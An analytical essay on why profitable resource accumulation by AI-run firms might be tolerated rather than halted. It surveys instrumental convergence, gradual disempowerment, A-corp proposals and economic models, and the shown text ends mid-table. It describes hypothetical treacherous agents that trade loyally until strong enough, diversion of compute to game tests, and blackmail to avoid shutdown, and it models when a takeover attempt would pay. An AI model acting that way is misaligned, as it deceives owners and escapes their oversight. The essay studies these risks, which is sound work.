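# Why profitable resource accumulation by AI agents might be tolerated rather than halted

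## The claim and the chain of steps behind it

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task over many steps without a person approving each one. If its users let it, it can trade, sign contracts and rent computers, and an agent that does these things well will direct more money and machinery than it started with. Some writers on AI risk warn that an agent could gather resources on a very large scale through ordinary business, and that owners and markets would reward the growth instead of stopping it.

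*Accumulation* here means growth in the money, computing power, contracts and physical infrastructure that an agent directs in practice, whoever legally owns them. People *tolerate* accumulation when they know about it, or could know, and let it continue. They *halt* it when they switch off the agent, withdraw its authority, freeze or seize assets, or break up the firm. The dispute is therefore about a decision that people make, often knowing the facts.

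Take a small trading firm as an example. A person owns it, but an AI agent makes its day-to-day decisions, which makes it an *AI-run firm*. Suppose it earns $10 million a year, pays $4 million to its owner and spends the other $6 million on computing power, which improves its forecasts and raises the next year's profit. (The figures are invented.)

Several parties could halt this. The owner can switch the agent off. Lenders can refuse new credit, and can call in existing loans if the firm breaks their terms. The cloud supplier can close the firm's account. A competition authority can fine the firm and in some countries seek its break-up, though competition law mostly concerns how a firm uses its market power and seldom growth itself. A financial supervisor can restrict or suspend the firm's permission to trade. A court can freeze its assets, but only after somebody brings a case. The owner,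 the lenders and the supplier all make money from the firm for as long as it runs. The public bodies don't, but they need legal grounds to act, and steady profit doesn't provide them.

### The five steps

The claim that the firm would go on growing, and that this could end badly, rests on a chain:

1. Agents with many different goals find money, computing power and infrastructure useful.
2. Lawful commerce supplies all of these.
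3. Growth through commerce resembles business success.
4. Those able to halt the growth gain from it, or lack grounds to act.
5. By the time the danger is plain, halting is costly or impossible.

Step 1 is about AI. Steps 2 to 4 are mostly about people and institutions: what others will sell to an AI-run firm, how observers interpret its accounts, and what owners and officials do next. Step 5 is about both, because an agent can become hard to halt when it is capable enough to resist or when customers and creditors have come to depend on the firm.

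Steps 1 to 4 are enough to produce tolerance, and step 5 would make that tolerance dangerous. If each step had an 80% chance of being true and the steps were independent, the whole chain would have about a one in three chance. The steps are probably not independent (a firm that many people profit from is also a firm that many people depend on), so the figure only illustrates how quickly the probability falls when several plausible steps must all be true.

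### Why different goals lead to the same resources

Step 1 rests on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal. Ten million dollars, for example, would help both a person who wants to cure malaria and a person who wants to own racehorses.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He used "drives" to mean tendencies of advanced AI systems "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and he counted acquiring resources among them. His usual example is a chess robot whose only goal is to win games. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) explains that the robot needs computers to run its algorithms and could use money to buy chess books and tutors. Its goal therefore gives it a use for money, even though nobody made money part of that goal.

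A little mathematics holds the core of this. Let S be the set of outcomes an agent can bring about with its present resources, and let U(x) be the value that its goal assigns to outcome x. If extra resources add possible outcomes and remove none, the new set S′ contains all of S. The best outcome in S′ is then worth at least as much as the best in S:

max U(x) over S′ ≥ max U(x) over S, for any U.

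The result holds for any goal. But it shows only that an agent with extra resources can achieve at least as much, not necessarily more, and it leaves out what it takes to get those resources.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis and described some of its limits. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that even a modest goal can support open-ended acquisition. An agent told to make 32 paperclips could always use more resources to recheck that it had made 32, but it would keep doing so only if no other action had a higher expected value. His case for unlimited acquisition also concerns a superintelligent agent with no serious rivals. He allows that further acquisition may often not be worthwhile for agents that compete with others of similar power.

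The trading firm is in that second position because it has many rivals. A more modest conclusion therefore applies to it, which is that the agent has reason to buy computing power as long as the purchase brings in more than it costs. A human manager would do the same, so for an AI-run firm step 1 is easy to accept and not very alarming on its own.

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018), a blog post from Utrecht University, rejects this line of thought as misguided. One natural objection is that a chess program searches over chess moves, and buying a computer is not a chess move. That seems right about chess programs, but it has much less force against an agent whose owner has given it a bank account and a contract with a cloud supplier, because the owner has then put purchases among its available moves.

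Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, agree that an agent needs money, energy and above all computing power whatever its goal, but draw a more hopeful conclusion. They argue that an agent that needs resources has something to lose, so a court that can take those resources away can influence what it does. They propose an "A-corp", a legal entity owned by identified people and run by AI agents, which could hold property and be sued. An agent in charge of one would have reason to obey the law even if it did not care about the law. The proposal depends on courts remaining able to seize the assets in practice, which step 5 puts in doubt.

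### From theft to trade

The early texts focus on crime. Omohundro's chess robot breaks into computers and robs banks, and in his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk from March 2008, he compares it to a sociopath obsessed with chess. People already halt bank robbers, so the claim about tolerated growth relies on trade, a milder way to get resources from others that Omohundro also lists. Bostrom allowed for it too. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of his 2014 book, lists economic productivity alongside hacking and social manipulation among the abilities that could help an AI system take control.

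Jerry Davis, who studies corporations at the University of Michigan, thinks an AI-run firm can get nearly everything it needs by trade alone (*Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees*, 2026). He lists what an enterprise typically requires: capital, labour, supplies, distribution and a legal entity. Markets offer all of these. Gig platforms already supply workers by the task, and some online retailers are little more than a web page that takes orders and passes them to vendors.

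Scholars disagree about whether governments could close those markets to an AI-run firm. Davis quotes the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki, who holds that American states compete so hard for incorporations that no government can effectively regulate algorithmic control of companies. Davis is less pessimistic and points to labour law, antitrust law, and company law that could require owners and directors to be known and human. Arbel and colleagues also resist LoPucki's conclusion, arguing that a state can attach conditions to access to American markets and to computing power. On either view, the firm gets its resources through markets whose rules governments write, so step 2 could stop being true if legislators changed those rules.

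### Why nobody would stop it

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), in the passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, describes how people might talk themselves out of stopping AI development. In the scenario, automated vehicles and weapons have accidents, engineers respond with smarter systems, which have fewer accidents, and the public concludes that smarter means safer. When a research group is later ready to release a far more general system, objectors face a history of false alarms, large industries with money at stake, researchers who have worked towards this for decades, and excellent test results. The group releases the system, and disaster follows.

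Bostrom's story is about a laboratory, and he offers it as a possibility, without evidence that people would behave this way. It applies to the trading firm only by analogy. The inference from good results to trustworthiness carries over best, because a profitable trading record is a long series of good results.

The closest precedent for this claim is the blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Ascended Economy?*, published on Slate Star Codex. It expands on a remark in the blog's *Book Review* (2016) of *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson's book about a future economy of emulated minds. Alexander imagines a company that makes car batteries. It replaces its inventor with a design algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with a business-running program. He notes that each replacement is a good decision for profit. Then an automated investment fund buys the company, and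 its customers become other automated companies, all without a machine seizing anything. This scenario is close to what later writers call *gradual disempowerment*, the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, with no sudden takeover.

Alexander doubted his own scenario. He thought human beings would remain "the stockholders of last resort", because some person has to put up the first capital, though he wasn't certain of that either. He also expected superintelligence to arrive in a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around it. He thought one advantage of the slow version was that people could see it coming. This is relevant to tolerance, which here means seeing the scenario coming and letting it continue.

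*Can we just pull the plug?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a blunter version of step 4. It argues that "it's hard to get companies to turn off their revenue streams", and cites AI companies that observed models planning to copy themselves and found reasons to dismiss each incident. This claim generalises from how a few companies had behaved by the time of writing, and later behaviour could contradict it.

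### Three cases that are easy to confuse

Suppose the trading firm has done well for five years. Three quite different things could be going on inside it.

**The agent grows the firm as its owner wishes.** Its purchases of computing power serve only the owner's profit. Any harm from the growth is an *external cost*, which falls on other people and so does not enter the owner's calculation. The owner has no private reason to halt the growth, and in many such firms nobody else has a good reason either.

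**The agent grows the firm to pursue its own goal, which so far also makes a profit.** It would use the computing power for something else if it could, but for now the best way to get more is to trade well and keep the owner content. The Alignment Forum's *Treacherous Turn* describes how an agent that is not yet strong enough to take what it wants does better by mutually beneficial trade. Bostrom calls the point when the agent stops cooperating the "treacherous turn". It need not follow a long deception. In one of his examples, an AI system's goal is to make its sponsor happy. It sincerely gives helpful answers and makes money until it becomes capable enough to find a more direct method, putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain.

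**The agent diverts resources at the owner's expense.** *Diversion* means using the owner's resources for a task the owner did not authorise. If the agent runs a tenth of the firm's machines on its own project, that is diversion, however good the profits are. Diversion takes something from the owner, so she has an ordinary motive to halt the agent as soon as she finds out.

The claim is strongest for the agent whose own aim coincides with profit. The danger is real in that case, and yet the owner loses nothing by it, so her self-interest gives no warning. Nor do the accounts. Let p be the probability, before anyone looks at results, that the agent has an aim of its own, and let L be the probability of five good years. If L is the same for a faithful agent and for one that is biding its time, then by Bayes' rule

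P(own aim | five good years) = pL / (pL + (1 − p)L) = p.

An owner learns nothing from five profitable years about whether her agent is loyal or treacherous. She could learn more by examining something other than profit, such as what the computers actually run. Owners may do too little of this because, as Arbel and colleagues argue, watching every decision would cost so much that the agent would no longer be worth having.

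A trading agent might acquire an aim of its own through training, according to Arbel and colleagues. Developers reward a model for good outputs, and the model may generalise from those examples in a way they did not intend, much as a puppy scolded in the living room may conclude that the bedroom is allowed. They also cite experiments in which models attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. Those experiments show that models can act against the people in charge of them under the right conditions, but not that an agent would keep a separate aim through years of profitable trading. That is probably the least supported assumption in the strongest version of the claim.

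### What evidence could bear on it

No owner has yet had to decide whether to halt a large, steadily profitable firm run by AI. All the evidence is therefore indirect, and each kind bears on a different part of the chain.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Informal argument | Whether the steps fit together, and which assumptions carry the weight | How often any step holds in practice |
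| Economic models | The conditions under which a profit-seeking owner would stop | Whether real owners are in those conditions |
| Simulations | What present agents do with a budget and a goal | What people do when their own money is at stake |
| Real AI-run businesses | Whether agents can earn and grow, and how owners react to small sums | How owners react to very large ones |
| Conduct of AI developers | Whether companies with much to lose ever stop | What the owner of an independent AI-run firm would do |
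| Studies of human overseers | How people judge profits they cannot explain | Whether they would judge an AI agent in the same way |
| Competition law and financial supervision | What grounds officials have, and when they have used them | Whether they would use them in time against a new kind of firm |

An owner who lets a profitable agent carry on has often made the right decision. Her inaction supports the claim only if she had, or could easily have had, information that should have led her to halt the agent. Famous cases can also mislead. When a manager shuts down a profitable trader early, no disaster follows and few people write about it. The well-known cases are therefore mostly traders whose managers left them alone until the losses came, and a collection of them will make tolerance look more common than it is.

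## Arguments that competition and dependence would keep owners from stopping

Most of the writing on why owners would leave a profitable agent running is informal. The writers describe an economy that slowly fills with AI agents, and ask when anybody would stop them. Their stories rely mainly on competition and dependence. Owners who hold their agents back lose out to competitors, and stopping becomes more expensive the longer people put it off, because they come to depend on the agents.

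### Two early versions

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described one such scenario in his essay *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning is good at pursuing goals that people can measure. A company can measure its profit, but it can't easily measure whether it makes its customers' lives better. For a while, pursuing profit does both. Christiano expected that as the systems grew more powerful, companies would earn more and more of their profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Many people would sense that something had gone wrong without knowing what to change, and a country that slowed down would fall behind the others.

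The second half of the essay is about systems that seek influence and behave well as long as good behaviour is the best way to get it. These are agents whose own aims happen to coincide with profit.

In *What multipolar failure looks like* (2021), Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, imagined a "production web" of companies that automate their management one after another because automated companies decide faster. These companies come to trade mostly with each other. Shareholders see growth, but they can't tell whether the activity still serves people. By the time everyone is sure it doesn't, the companies supply so many basic needs that nobody can shut them down.

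No company in Critch's story has to want this outcome. If one owner runs her company more carefully, other companies take over its business and the web continues much as before. His version is therefore harder to answer than a story about a single treacherous agent, because finding and removing a bad agent would not help.

### How competition could remove oversight

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, describes how oversight might disappear inside one company, in a story he presents as hypothetical and speculative. At first people check the AI's work carefully. After months or years of finding nothing to correct, the company drops the checks to save money. It then gives the AI vaguer tasks, such as planning a whole marketing campaign based on past successes. The AI gets access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire so that it can carry out its plans.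 The owner gives up control without ever deciding to, through a series of savings that each look sensible at the time.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, made a general argument out of this kind of story. The part about firms needs four premises:

1. AI systems come to make better and faster decisions than human managers about investment, supplies and the use of resources.
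2. Strict human oversight gives up much of that advantage, because AI labour is too fast, too large in scale and too complex for people to follow.
3. Firms that give up the advantage lose business and capital to firms that keep it.
4. People fail to coordinate on rules that would keep oversight in place everywhere.

Kulveit and colleagues mention other pressures to replace people with AI. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert needs years of training. Employers must also deal with minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions for people, but face few similar costs for the AI systems that replace them. For the fourth premise, Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies which profit from replacing people will use some of the profit to influence politics and public opinion, which makes protective rules harder to pass.

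The argument depends heavily on its second premise, which may be wrong for many kinds of oversight. Checking an agent costs money, but so do its mistakes. Arbel and colleagues expect competition to reward careful control. In their account, if an AI manager gives broad powers to the wrong sub-agents, they will waste the firm's money. The firm then can't pay for computing power and closes, leaving the firms whose managers delegated cautiously.

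These two predictions can both be true, because they concern different controls. Competition favours controls that protect a firm from its own agents. It does much less to favour controls that protect everybody else, since the firm doesn't bear the harm they prevent. Hendrycks gives the example of one company that tells its agent not to break the law and another that tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has all the options of the first and more, so it will sometimes earn more. The second company's owner still has a strong reason to stop the agent from stealing from her, but she loses money by switching to the stricter instruction.

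The pressure may also work slowly. Suppose a firm with close oversight grows by 10% a year and a less careful rival grows by 15%. If they start at the same size, the rival is about 2.4 times as large after twenty years. The careful firm has lost ground, but it still exists and its owner can still halt her agent. Competition removes oversight quickly only where the advantage is large, or where customers all move to the cheapest or fastest supplier, as they may in some kinds of trading. (Economists have formal results on how well markets discipline firms, and these do not all favour the argument.)

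An owner who comes to think that her agent is dangerous can still switch it off despite competition, but she would give up her income, and a rival's agent may take over the same business the next day. She could reasonably conclude that her sacrifice would achieve very little. A rule that applied to all the firms at once would remove that excuse, which is why the argument depends so heavily on the fourth premise.

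### Prosperity with less influence

The argument about firms rests on a broader claim about why economies serve people. Kulveit and colleagues point out that households account for about 70% of spending in the United States, and that about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. People have money to spend mostly because somebody needs their work. Governments also need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems did the work instead, companies and states would need people less and would lose much of their reason to give people what they want.

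This is the core of the process described in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or become richer while their share of economic decisions shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because AI-run activity outbids them for land, energy and raw materials.

The relative version matters more for explaining tolerance because it could look like success. Suppose household spending starts at 70% of the economy and doubles while the economy grows twentyfold. Households are then twice as well off, but their share has fallen to 7%. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise early in automation and collapse only shortly before machines can do everything, so workers would also have little to complain about while complaints could still have an effect.

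It is less clear that prosperity would hide the loss. Statistical offices publish labour's share of income, and a fall from 60% to 30% would be widely discussed by economists and in the press. People might well know that their influence was shrinking and tolerate it because they were comfortable.

Governments might also be slow to act. According to Kulveit and colleagues, a state that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits has less to fear from its citizens and more from a fall in those profits. The officials who could halt an AI-run firm would then, much like its owner, have a financial reason to keep it running.

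### The rising cost of switching off

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) puts more weight on dependence. It argues that competition drives adoption, because managers who refuse to let AI guide their decisions fall behind those who accept it. Once AI-managed operations set the pace of business, other companies need still more AI to keep up. In this account, the systems begin with emails and administrative work and end up running departments and supply chains, while people lose the skills they would need to take over again. The paper compares the systems to the power grid, which nobody could now shut off without immense harm, and concludes that stopping them becomes more harmful as people's livelihoods come to depend on them.

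A person or institution with the power to halt an agent will do so when the harm they expect from letting it continue exceeds what halting would cost them. Early on, halting would cost little, but the expected harm is also small because nothing has gone wrong and the danger is speculative. Later there may be good evidence of danger, but by then the cost of halting has grown too. Suppose the expected harm rises from $5 million to $5 billion over ten years, while the cost of halting rises a thousandfold, from $10 million to $10 billion. If the two grow at the same rate, the expected harm stays below the cost of halting throughout.

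The argument works only if C keeps pace with H, which depends heavily on what people want to switch off. If the trading firm from the last section closed tomorrow, its clients would move to other firms, its owner would lose $4 million a year, and almost nobody else would notice. A firm becomes costly to halt when it is very large or supplies something that no one else can supply at short notice. The power grid comparison fits a single firm badly, though it does fit an economy in which nearly every firm relies on AI agents.

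C also depends on preparation. A government could require essential services to keep staff who can run them without AI, much as a hospital keeps a backup generator for power cuts. But standby staff cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong, so competition discourages keeping them. Kulveit and colleagues describe skills disappearing even before automation is complete, because people stop training for tasks they expect machines to take over.

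*Superintelligence Strategy* also gives a reason to think that someone might stop a dangerous system. It mainly proposes a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's AI project that looks like a bid for dominance, by cyberattack or even by strikes on data centres. Unlike an owner, a rival state gets none of the profit and loses comparatively little from a shutdown. The paper therefore describes both owners and citizens who would lose too much by shutting a system down and foreign governments who may be eager to do it for them. The threat concerns projects to build extremely capable AI, though, and a state seems unlikely to bomb a data centre because a trading firm there had done well for several years.

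### Corporations, trust and resistance

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, objected in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that this kind of reasoning seems to prove too much, because it would also apply to corporations. Corporations pursue goals, can do far more than any individual, and have aims that don't match those of humanity as a whole. They also gather resources, and owners and markets reward them for it. If these features were enough for catastrophe, ordinary corporations should already have caused one. Most people don't think they have, or that they are about to.

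Kulveit and colleagues claim that institutions stay roughly in line with human interests because they need people, which may be what separates ordinary corporations from AI-run firms. A corporation needs employees, who can resign, strike or talk to a journalist, and customers with wages to spend. An AI-run firm that sells mainly to other AI-run firms would need far fewer of either. If this explanation is right, corporations' good record depends on a need for people that would fade as automation proceeds, so it is weak evidence about what would follow.

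It may not be the whole explanation, because laws, courts and rival firms also constrain corporations, and these would still exist in an economy full of AI agents. Grace's comparison therefore narrows the argument but doesn't refute it. The danger has to come from the loss of human participation, or from agents far more capable than any group of people, and not just from the growth of a powerful, profit-seeking organisation.

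Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, raise a different doubt in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that nobody would give an AI consequential power until it had performed reliably where less was at stake, and that a system prone to disastrously misunderstanding its instructions would fail those earlier tests. They therefore see the slow process of earning trust as a safeguard.

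This objection describes quite well how companies adopt software, and it deals with agents that are merely bad at their jobs. But in Hendrycks's story, too, the company gives the agent power because it has performed well for a long time. The two sides disagree about what that record shows. It is strong evidence that the agent is competent but, as with the trading firm's five good years, weak evidence that it is loyal. The objection also has little force against Critch's web of companies, in which every agent could deserve its own owner's trust.

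In a sociological critique, *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, give too thin an account of society. In his reading, the mechanisms they contain are only ones in which each change makes the next one worse. He finds no feedback that would slow the process down, and above all no people organising against it.

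Jedlička points out that disruptive machines have provoked revolts before. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. When the Writers Guild of America went on strike in 2023, its demands included limits on AI. The workers threatened by AI are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising than earlier victims of automation. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to take different paths because their institutions differ, so he doubts that disempowerment would be the same everywhere.

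He acknowledges that the machine-breakers often had only a short-lived effect and that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. He also predicts an "AI-loyalist" bloc of employees, suppliers and investors whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry and who would defend it politically. This prediction closely resembles the dependence argument, except that the loyalists have opponents and might lose.

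People also need a grievance before they resist. A company that lays off ten thousand people will create one, but a trading firm that never employed anyone may grow for years without provoking opposition. The critique is therefore a good reason to expect conflict over mass automation, but a weaker reason to expect objections to a single profitable agent. Jedlička adds that the public could blame AI companies for job losses caused by poor management, so popular resistance might halt firms that were not responsible.

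### The case for lawful accumulation

All the objections so far share the premise that large-scale accumulation by AI agents would be bad. Arbel and colleagues argue that if agents are going to want resources anyway, the law should give agents an open way to acquire them. The A-corp, the entity owned by people and run by AI agents, is meant to provide this.

In rough outline, a person would set up an A-corp and disclose that she owns it. Any later change of ownership would take effect only once it is on the public record. She would give an AI manager a secret digital key that lets it sign contracts and spend the A-corp's money. The manager could also give other agents limited permissions, such as viewing network settings without changing them or spending up to $100. Every action would carry a digital signature that links it to the A-corp and its owner.

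Banks and suppliers would check the signature against a national registry. The registry could also list what each agent may do. For example, an agent might be allowed to commit the A-corp to no more than $10,000, in one market, until a certain date. A transaction outside those limits would fail, as a card payment does above the cardholder's limit.

Arbel and colleagues don't think voluntary use would be enough. The victim of an accident never chose to deal with the agent that caused it. Some agents would lie about who owned them, and some of their trading partners would prefer not to know. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law eventually to require registration for agents that take significant actions, and to require businesses to verify it through checks modeled on banks' know-your-customer checks. Owners would normally risk only what they had put in, but courts could reach their other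 property in cases such as fraud or inadequate funding.

Under such a regime, an agent's wealth would be visible and taxable, and a court could confiscate it. An agent outside the system would struggle to buy computing power, because sellers would have no legal protection when dealing with it.

Arbel and colleagues take seriously the worry that A-corps would give a treacherous agent resources it could not otherwise collect, and they offer four answers. The agent would gather its resources where legal authorities can monitor and seize them, and without A-corps it would look for less visible ways. A lawful path to steady gains would also make going rogue less attractive. Other A-corps that profit from trade and order would have their own reasons to act against a rogue. Finally, people could monitor A-corps with the same tools that A-corps would need to monitor their own sub-agents.

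A rough calculation illustrates the answer about incentives. Let V be the value the agent places on its lawful future and W the value of a successful takeover, and suppose a failed attempt leaves it with nothing. An attempt is then worthwhile only if its chance of success, p, is greater than V/W. If W is 100 and V is 10, the agent stays within the law as long as p is below 10%. If lawful growth raises V to 30, the threshold rises to 30%, which is the effect Arbel and colleagues have in mind. But the same growth gives the agent more resources for a takeover. If p rises from 5% to 20%, the agent still prefers the lawful path, but if p rises to 35%, the A-corp has made the attempt worthwhile. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, and the answer probably changes as agents become more capable.

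Help from other A-corps is also uncertain. They might defend the legal order they profit from, but if many of them run on copies of one model, they may share the rogue's aim. Arbel and colleagues suggest that voters could require AI systems to be trained in different ways so that they don't all have the same goals.

They then consider the objection that successful A-corps would come to own much of the economy and so speed up gradual disempowerment. They first reply that without A-corps, there is a good chance the returns from automation would go to the few companies that own the technology. The state could tax A-corps and give the money to people who had lost their jobs, or to everyone. These taxes might discourage work less than taxes on human workers do, since an AI may have no clear notion of leisure and so no reason to work less. For losses of power that money can't repair, they rely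 on politics. People would still vote, and could keep AI out of critical sectors or let A-corps grow only as they built up a record of trustworthiness.

They differ most sharply here from Kulveit and colleagues, who doubt that votes would still constrain states once those states no longer needed people's work and taxes. A licence that tied an A-corp's size to a good record would also be unreliable, because a good record is weak evidence of loyalty. Courts ordinarily confiscate a firm's assets after it has harmed someone or broken a contract, so they would have no grounds to act against an A-corp that grew lawfully and paid its debts. The proposal would make wrongdoing much easier to halt, but legislators would still have to pass a law to halt lawful growth.

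In a footnote, Arbel and colleagues admit a further problem. An owner has no natural reason to let her A-corp's assets serve the AI's private goals, and she might take everything out as dividends and wind the firm up. This gives her a cheap and legal way to halt accumulation, but it also weakens the incentive, because an agent that expects to lose its gains to the owner has less reason to prefer the lawful path. They reply that the owner of a successful A-corp might rationally pay her AI a salary, in the form of permission to spend some of the assets on its own goals. Such spending would not be diversion, since the owner would have authorised it. This would be a clear case of tolerance, since she would be letting the agent accumulate for its own purposes because the arrangement made her richer.

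### How fast growth would have to be

Dividends also slow a firm's growth. If a firm earns a return r on its assets and keeps a share b of its earnings, it grows at the rate g = b × r. The trading firm pays out $4 million of every $10 million it earns, so b is 0.6. To grow by 40% a year from its own profits, it must earn about 67% a year on its assets. To double every year, it must earn about 167%.

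Suppose that it could. The time it takes to grow from one size to another is

t = ln(final size ÷ initial size) ÷ ln(1 + g).

Starting from $1 million, this gives:

| Growth per year | Years to reach $1 billion | Years to reach $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72 | 145 |
| 40% | 21 | 41 |
| 100% | 10 | 20 |
| 300% | 5 | 10 |

A single firm that funds its own growth can't easily become dangerous soon without attracting attention. At 10% a year, it could pass for an ordinary success, but it would not become very large within a human lifetime. If it doubled every year, it would reach a trillion dollars in about twenty years, with half of that arriving in the final year, but journalists, competitors and tax authorities would have taken an interest long before then. If people first noticed the firm when it was worth $1 billion, they would still have ten years to act, or about twenty if it grew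 at 40% a year.

That rules out the claim that the firm would keep growing because nobody noticed. It does not show that anyone would halt the firm, because the competition and dependence arguments are about people who see the growth and have reasons to allow it.

If investors give an agent $1 billion at the start, the time it takes to reach $1 trillion falls by half, to about twenty years at 40% annual growth and ten at 100%. A good record attracts this kind of money. Investors will want to see accounts, so the growth will be no less visible, but more people will profit from it.

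Growth could be less conspicuous if it were spread across many separate firms. A thousand firms that start with $1 million each and grow by 40% a year would be worth about $1 billion each after 21 years, or about $1 trillion together. A single firm starting with $1 billion would reach the same total just as quickly, but none of the thousand would become large enough to stand out. Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding each new A-corp to discourage agents from creating many of them, though that cost would have to be high to deter a firm with $1 million.

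A thousand firms pose a combined danger only if their agents share an aim, or if together they do harm that none of them does alone, as in Critch's production web. In either case an individual owner is badly placed to notice, because each owner would see one healthy company. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, warn that failures can arise between the agents of different organisations, where no single organisation's controls can reach them. The A-corp registry would list all thousand firms, with their owners and their managers' keys, but an official could not tell from those entries alone whether the same AI model managed them all.

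## Economic models of when a profit-seeking owner stops an AI agent

The informal arguments describe owners who weigh profit against danger, but they seldom say when the danger would win. A simple rule makes the question more exact. Suppose an owner cares only about money and judges a gamble by its average result. She keeps her agent running for another year as long as

R > p × F

where R is the year's profit, p is the chance of a disaster during the year, and F is the most she can lose. Society also has to count the harm to other people. If that harm is H, a halt is worthwhile for society as a whole once p × H exceeds R. (The firm's assets would go to the victims, so they don't add to the total.)

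A larger version of the trading firm, again with invented figures, earns $50 million a year. Each year it has a 2% chance of a disaster, perhaps a failure that spreads to its trading partners, that would cost other people $10 billion. The owner has $500 million in the firm, which is the most she can lose under *limited liability*, the rule that a company's owners normally lose only what they put in. Her expected loss is $10 million a year, well below her profit, so she continues. Other people's expected loss is $200 million a year, or $190 million if they would recover everything the firm owns.

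This owner would switch the agent off only if the yearly chance of disaster rose above 10%, although society would gain from a halt at anything above 0.5%. Between those two figures, she knowingly tolerates the danger, even without pressure from competitors.

The owner stops when the yearly chance of ruin reaches R divided by F, which is the firm's yearly return on its assets. The more profitable the firm is for its size, the more danger she will accept. The trading firm needed a return of about 67% to grow by 40% a year, so by this rule the owner of such a firm would carry on until the chance of ruin reached 67% a year. Real owners would mostly stop sooner, because they dislike risk, have other uses for their money, and care about their reputations and staying out of prison. But the rule suggests that owners of the fastest-growing firms have the least financial reason to stop.

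### Owners who cannot pay for the harm

Economists who study accidents have long examined this gap between private and social cost. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed people and firms that might cause more harm than they could pay for. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. An electricity company with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it can lose only the $100 million. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, credits the first analyses to Shavell and to two slightly earlier works, one by Summers and one by Landes and Posner.

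Shavell distinguished between deciding how carefully to carry on a risky activity and deciding whether to carry it on at all. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes. A firm with very few assets then takes no care, and care increases as its assets grow. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Even a fairly poor firm then has a strong reason to be careful, because it avoids all liability by meeting the standard.

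The negligence rule has much less effect on the decision to stop. A firm that has taken the required care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it may carry on an activity that does more harm than good, however rich it is. Courts could therefore get owners to supervise their agents properly but not to shut down the ones that do more harm than good.

*When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* notes that firms unable to pay in full for the harm they cause can, under certain conditions, take too many precautions instead of too few. It argues that this can't happen when precautions reduce only the size of an accident and not its likelihood. Both points concern how carefully a firm operates, and neither gives its owner a new reason to close it.

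People outside the firm face a similar calculation. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) describes an AI that can buy zinc or steal it, and people who then decide whether to punish a theft. They punish only if the theft costs them more than the punishment would. The AI foresees this, so it buys when the threat of punishment is credible and steals when it isn't. Thompson concludes that people may sensibly tolerate some harm from AI, much as societies tolerate some crime because perfect enforcement would cost too much.

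Thompson treats the people harmed as a single decision-maker, which probably makes halting the agent look easier than it is. If a million people share the trading firm's expected harm equally, each loses $200 a year, which is too little for any of them to pay for a lawsuit to prevent it.

### How markets might restrain diversion

The discussion so far has treated the chance of disaster as fixed. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, November 2026), a Bank for International Settlements working paper, makes it depend on what the agents do.

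In the basic version, many small firms each give an AI agent a stock of computing capacity. The agent splits this capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task. Pinter's example is a software agent that spends computing power on passing performance tests without producing the software its firm needs. The agent values both the firm's profit and its own score on the unauthorised task. The firm's owner knows this but can't control the split. She then hires workers, who produce goods with the capacity left for useful work. Finally, a disaster may strike all the firms at once, and it becomes more likely as the total capacity diverted rises.

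An agent that diverts anything at all keeps going until

m × Πₐ = ψ / (b₀ + b)

The symbols mean the following:

- Πₐ is the marginal profit of useful capacity, the extra profit from one more unit of it.
- m is the share of profit that the firm can expect to keep after allowing for the shared disaster. If the disaster has probability q and leaves a fraction ρ of income, then m = 1 − q + ρq.
- b is the amount of capacity that the agent diverts.
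- ψ is the weight that the agent puts on the unauthorised task.
- b₀ is a positive constant. The smaller it is, the faster the reward from further diversion falls away.

The left side is the expected profit lost by diverting one more unit, and the right side is what the agent gains from it. If the loss already exceeds the gain for the first unit, the agent diverts nothing, even if it has a bad aim.

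If marginal profit is fixed at k, the condition becomes b = ψ/(mk) − b₀. The results below use ψ = 10 and b₀ = 1. All these numbers are illustrative and don't come from Pinter.

| Marginal profit k | Share of profit kept m | Diversion b |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 5.25 |

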